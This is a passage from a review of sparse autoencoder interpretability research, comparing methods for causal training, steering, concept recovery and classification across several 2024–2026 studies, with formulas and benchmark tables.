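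Menon and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and expect any similar method to have its own biases. In June 2025, the institute where Menon and Shrivastava worked still described it as demonstrated on formal grammars (IIIT Hyderabad, 2025). No test on natural language appears to have followed.

### Other changes to SAE training

Before the causal loss, Dan Braun and others had also tried to make SAEs reflect what a model computes. Earlier in 2024, they proposed end-to-end SAEs, with a training objective meant to make the SAE learn about the model rather than the data set. Menon and colleagues cite this work and report that end-to-end SAEs improved on standard SAEs in reconstruction and interpretability.

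Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training to simplify the connections between latents. They train two top-k SAEs together, one on the input $x$ of an MLP and one on its output $y$. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives $J_{ij}$ that record how much output latent $i$ changes when input latent $j$ changes slightly. The loss penalizes the size of its entries:

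$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

The penalty pushes most entries of the Jacobian towards zero, so each output latent depends on only a few input latents. The full Jacobian for one training batch could have about a trillion entries, but only $k$ latents are active on each side, so at most $k \times k$ entries per token have to be computed. Training a pair of SAEs therefore takes only about twice as long as training one standard SAE. In language models with up to 410 million parameters, the method made the connections much sparser, while reconstruction quality fell slightly and the latents stayed about as interpretable as before.

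Farnik and colleagues also found that the MLP is approximately linear when they express its inputs and outputs in these latents. This result, from models trained on ordinary text, gives some support to the idea that MLPs suit a loss that rewards linearity. The two methods also share some limits. The Jacobian method covers only a single MLP and excludes attention. Its penalty, like the causal loss, is lowest when latents have no effect, so the other loss terms must preserve the connections that matter.

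Ekdeep Singh Lubana, who devised the causal loss, later returned to the structure of sequences for a different purpose in *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025). They point out that the standard SAE loss sums a separate term for each token, which amounts to assuming that the concepts at one position are independent of those at any other. In the language models they examined, however, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations, and the activations occupied more dimensions later in the text.

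Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a new part orthogonal to it, and requires only the new part to be sparse. The predictable part tracked slower structure, such as the boundaries between events in a story, which existing SAEs captured poorly. The method uses the relation between tokens more directly than the causal loss, since it models what the context contributes. But it is designed to describe the activations better, and its objective does not reward latents for changing the model's output.

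Researchers can also train an SAE in the ordinary way and then search it for causally influential latents. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) uses gradients to identify the latents with the most causal influence on a given output. This avoids the causal loss's bias towards linear effects, but it can only find influential latents that ordinary training has produced.

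## The result among other negative findings on sparse autoencoders

By late 2026, researchers had published many negative results on SAEs, in support of three claims: that latents lack the causal effects their descriptions suggest, that SAEs fail to recover the true factors behind the activations, and that SAEs do no better than simpler tools on practical tasks. Each claim can be true without the others. For example, a latent could track a real factor that the model never uses, and an SAE could be useful without recovering the true factors.

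Menon and colleagues tested the claim about causal effects. Their results on recovery were fairly encouraging, because they found latents that closely matched the grammar. They did not try any practical task.

### Effects that reach the wrong concepts

A month before Menon et al. appeared, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether SAEs separate knowledge of a city's country from knowledge of its continent. They took four public SAEs for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and 40 cities that the model knew. For each SAE, they trained a mask to pick out the latents that carry the country, then replaced the values of those latents with their values for another city. If Tokyo's country latents replace those of Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. The score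 is the average of how often the country changes as intended and how often the continent stays the same.

At an early layer, the best of the four SAEs, a top-k SAE from OpenAI, scored 73%, and the other three scored between 43% and 59%. Individual neurons scored 71%, but they were a weak baseline because the mask replaced 89% of them. A supervised method that learns directions from examples of such swaps reached 94%, so the activations did contain separate directions for the two facts. Two of the weaker SAEs were trained end-to-end, and Chaudhary and Geiger saw no sign that this training helped separate the facts.

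These latents affected the output. With the top-k SAE, the swap changed the country 95% of the time but preserved the continent only 51% of the time. Menon and colleagues found a different failure, in which the latents they clamped had no visible effect.

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, November 2024) compared several ways of changing a model's internal activity. Their success varied across concepts and models. For simple, concrete changes, SAEs did worse than lens methods, which translate activations directly into vocabulary items. The interventions often made the model's text less coherent, and prompting worked better.

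Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), including Lubana, who also co-authored Menon et al., came closest to repeating the formal-language experiment on models trained on ordinary text in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used a grammar to generate 382,884 English sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They ran the sentences through two public language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several types of SAE on the activations. They could also make two concepts occur together more often in the training sentences, to test whether the SAEs would fail to separate them.

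The SAEs did well on most correlational measures. Most latents responded to only one concept, and a simple classifier could identify all four concepts from the latents. However, each concept was spread over many latents, and a classifier needed at least ten of them before adding more brought diminishing returns.

Mueller and colleagues then steered the models, meaning that they changed a latent to push the model towards a concept. For each concept value, such as positive sentiment, they used gradients to find the latent with the largest estimated effect and clamped it to five times its maximum. Classifiers on the model's last layer measured how the log-probability of every value changed. The selectivity of the latent for value $i$ compares the change in its target with the changes in all values $j$ of the other three concepts:

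$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta \log p(z_i)|}{\sum_j |\Delta \log p(z_j)|}$$

Steering raised the target as intended, but average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, SAE type and training correlation. At a selectivity of 0.25, the unrelated values together move four times as much as the target, but there are seven to nine of them, so a typical one still moves less than the target. The side effects were also predictable, since steering two latents together produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

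Three differences in method could explain why these latents had effects and those of Menon and colleagues did not. Mueller and colleagues clamped latents well beyond their normal range, chose them for their estimated effect, and used a measure that can register changes too small to alter the text. In both experiments, a latent's correlation with a concept was a poor guide to the effect of changing the latent.

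### Detecting a concept and controlling it

One explanation is that the latents that detect a concept are usually not the ones that make the model express it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. They first multiplied a latent's decoder direction by the model's final matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, and kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The latent's input score is the fraction of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list.

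For the output score, they amplified the latent while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience," and checked whether tokens from the list became likely. They calculated

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the list's best-placed token, $r$ is its rank among the model's predictions and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in $P$ caused by amplifying the latent.

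Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. Most latents had either a high input score or a high output score, with the other near zero. Latents in the first half of the layers typically had high input scores, and those in the last third typically had high output scores. A latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" but could not steer the model towards it. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero, yet amplifying it made the model write fluently about hair.

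Menon and colleagues chose their latents by correlation with the text so far, which is a way of finding detectors, so on this account they should have expected weak control. However, the output score identifies only latents that promote the tokens on their own list. It might fail to identify an adjective latent that could matter by causing the second block to predict a noun. The "primary" latent had this kind of effect at high strength, making the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". Menon and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the adjective latent, but only within its normal range.

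In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found a gap between detection and control on a larger scale. They tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it. For steering, a language model graded each text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade reduces it sharply.

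| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen by detection on labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe (a classifier trained on activations) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

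Selecting SAE latents for better concept detection raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering, so the gap between detection and steering is not unique to SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), however, found in *Steering LLMs?* that latents chosen only for detection could steer a model towards their topics, which surprised them. They matched latents to the topic tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Filtering the latents by output score as well made little difference. They kept only the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag, whereas Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept on a fixed list. Very good detectors of broad topics may therefore be better at steering than detectors in general.

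Correlation may also miss useful latents when a concept is split among several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that using only the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Latents that pointed in a similar direction to a linear probe for the concept tended to steer about equally well, so adding these neighbours to the selection may help.

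### Recovering the true factors

The results on recovery concern whether an SAE finds the right directions, regardless of how the model uses them. *Projecting Assumptions*, which reused the English grammar of Menon et al., traces failures to assumptions built into each type of SAE. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. Top-k latents compete to be active, which suits concepts that differ in angle. But a top-k SAE uses the same number of latents for every token, so it fits poorly when some concepts span more dimensions than others. If this is right, changing the type of SAE can reveal some concepts and hide others, and a failed search for a concept doesn't show that the model lacks it.

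Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested recovery without a language model. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built artificial activations from them:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if factor $i$ is present and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average, 20 factors were present at once. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so their settings matched the data exactly.

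When some factors were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three types recovered only 7–9% of the factors, almost all of them common ones, while top-k recovered 43%. When every factor was equally common, top-k recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none, though those three still explained about 67% of the variance. Menon and colleagues also got their best results with top-k, but they used a different measure, and their grammars have far fewer categories to find.

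Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on standard tests:

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying text with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
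| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row comes from RAVEL, the benchmark used in Chaudhary and Geiger's city test. A good score on RAVEL does not show that an SAE has found the model's own factors, because a set of partly random directions can score as well.

The partly random baselines could still learn a good deal, however. In one, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a target at right angles to its starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline's directions could therefore move a long way towards useful ones, which makes the results stronger evidence against the tests than against the SAEs.

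### Usefulness compared with simpler tools

Nobody knows the true factors of a large model, so some researchers judged SAEs by whether they help with a task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 data sets with yes-or-no labels and trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They expected SAE latents to help most under difficult conditions, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. To imitate how a practitioner would choose a method, they picked the one that did best on validation data, once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without, and compared the two picks on test data. Including SAE classifiers did not consistently improve the results.

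A good correlation can mislead, as with one latent that tracked the English words "living room" rather than the idea of a living room. It identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on the same scale as the detection scores above. After translation into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognize harmful requests and tested them on new data and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the new data. Classifiers using a few SAE latents did nearly as well on data similar to the training data but generalized less well to new data. This and other failures led the team to lower the priority of SAE research, though they still considered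 SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour in models.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment did not test whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. He argued that, even with a perfect SAE, a classifier limited to a few latents might generalize no better than one that uses all the activations. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggested that the SAEs had missed the right concepts. Marks's point is a good reason not to treat poor task performance as proof that an SAE failed to recover the right concepts. It does not affect the clamping experiments, which test whether the model uses a latent and do not depend on what would help a classifier.

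SAEs scored far below prompting and fine-tuning on AxBench's steering task. Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark on Gemma-2-9B, filtering out latents with low output scores, and reported a two- to threefold improvement. Part of this improvement came from the rerun itself, where SAEs scored higher than in the original even without the filter. In the rerun, the strictest filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other. The filter also drops concepts whose latents fail it, while the competing methods' scores include every concept.

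Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a "partial rebuttal" of AxBench. When they labelled latents with their own method, SAE steering on several Stack Exchange sites came close to the published LoRA score but remained behind prompting. The comparison with LoRA is indirect because they took its score from Wu and colleagues, who had used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new, simpler labels than on the original ones, so LoRA might have done so too. Their results show that poor labels had hidden some of what SAEs can do, but prompting is still the better way to control a model's text.

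### How other researchers used the paper

*Projecting Assumptions* cites Menon et al. and Bhalla et al. as evidence of a "lack of causality" in SAEs, and suggests that the biases of each SAE type may be the cause. "Lack of causality" is too strong a description of Menon et al.'s experiment, which clamped only five of the latents with published scores. Lubana is an author of both *Projecting Assumptions* and Menon et al., so the citation is not a sign of wider influence.

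Others left Menon et al. out of their lists of negative results, which is reasonable because those lists concern practical tasks. In February 2025, four months after the paper appeared, Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that they knew of only two negative results on such tasks, one from Chaudhary and Geiger and the other from a 2024 paper by Eoin Farrell and others on removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model. The DeepMind team listed Kantamneni et al., Farrell et al. and AxBench as parallel negative results.

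### SAE research in late 2026

Researchers were still improving SAEs in 2026, but with narrower aims than in 2024. Those working on steering were looking for better ways to choose and combine latents. Jørgensen and Hansen, who describe steering as controlled damage to the model, recommend SAEs for research rather than for controlling models in commercial use.

Other recent work recommends ways to test SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues propose comparing any new type of SAE with their partly random baselines. Mueller and colleagues argue for measuring several concepts at once when steering a model, because testing only the target concept would miss the side effects they found.
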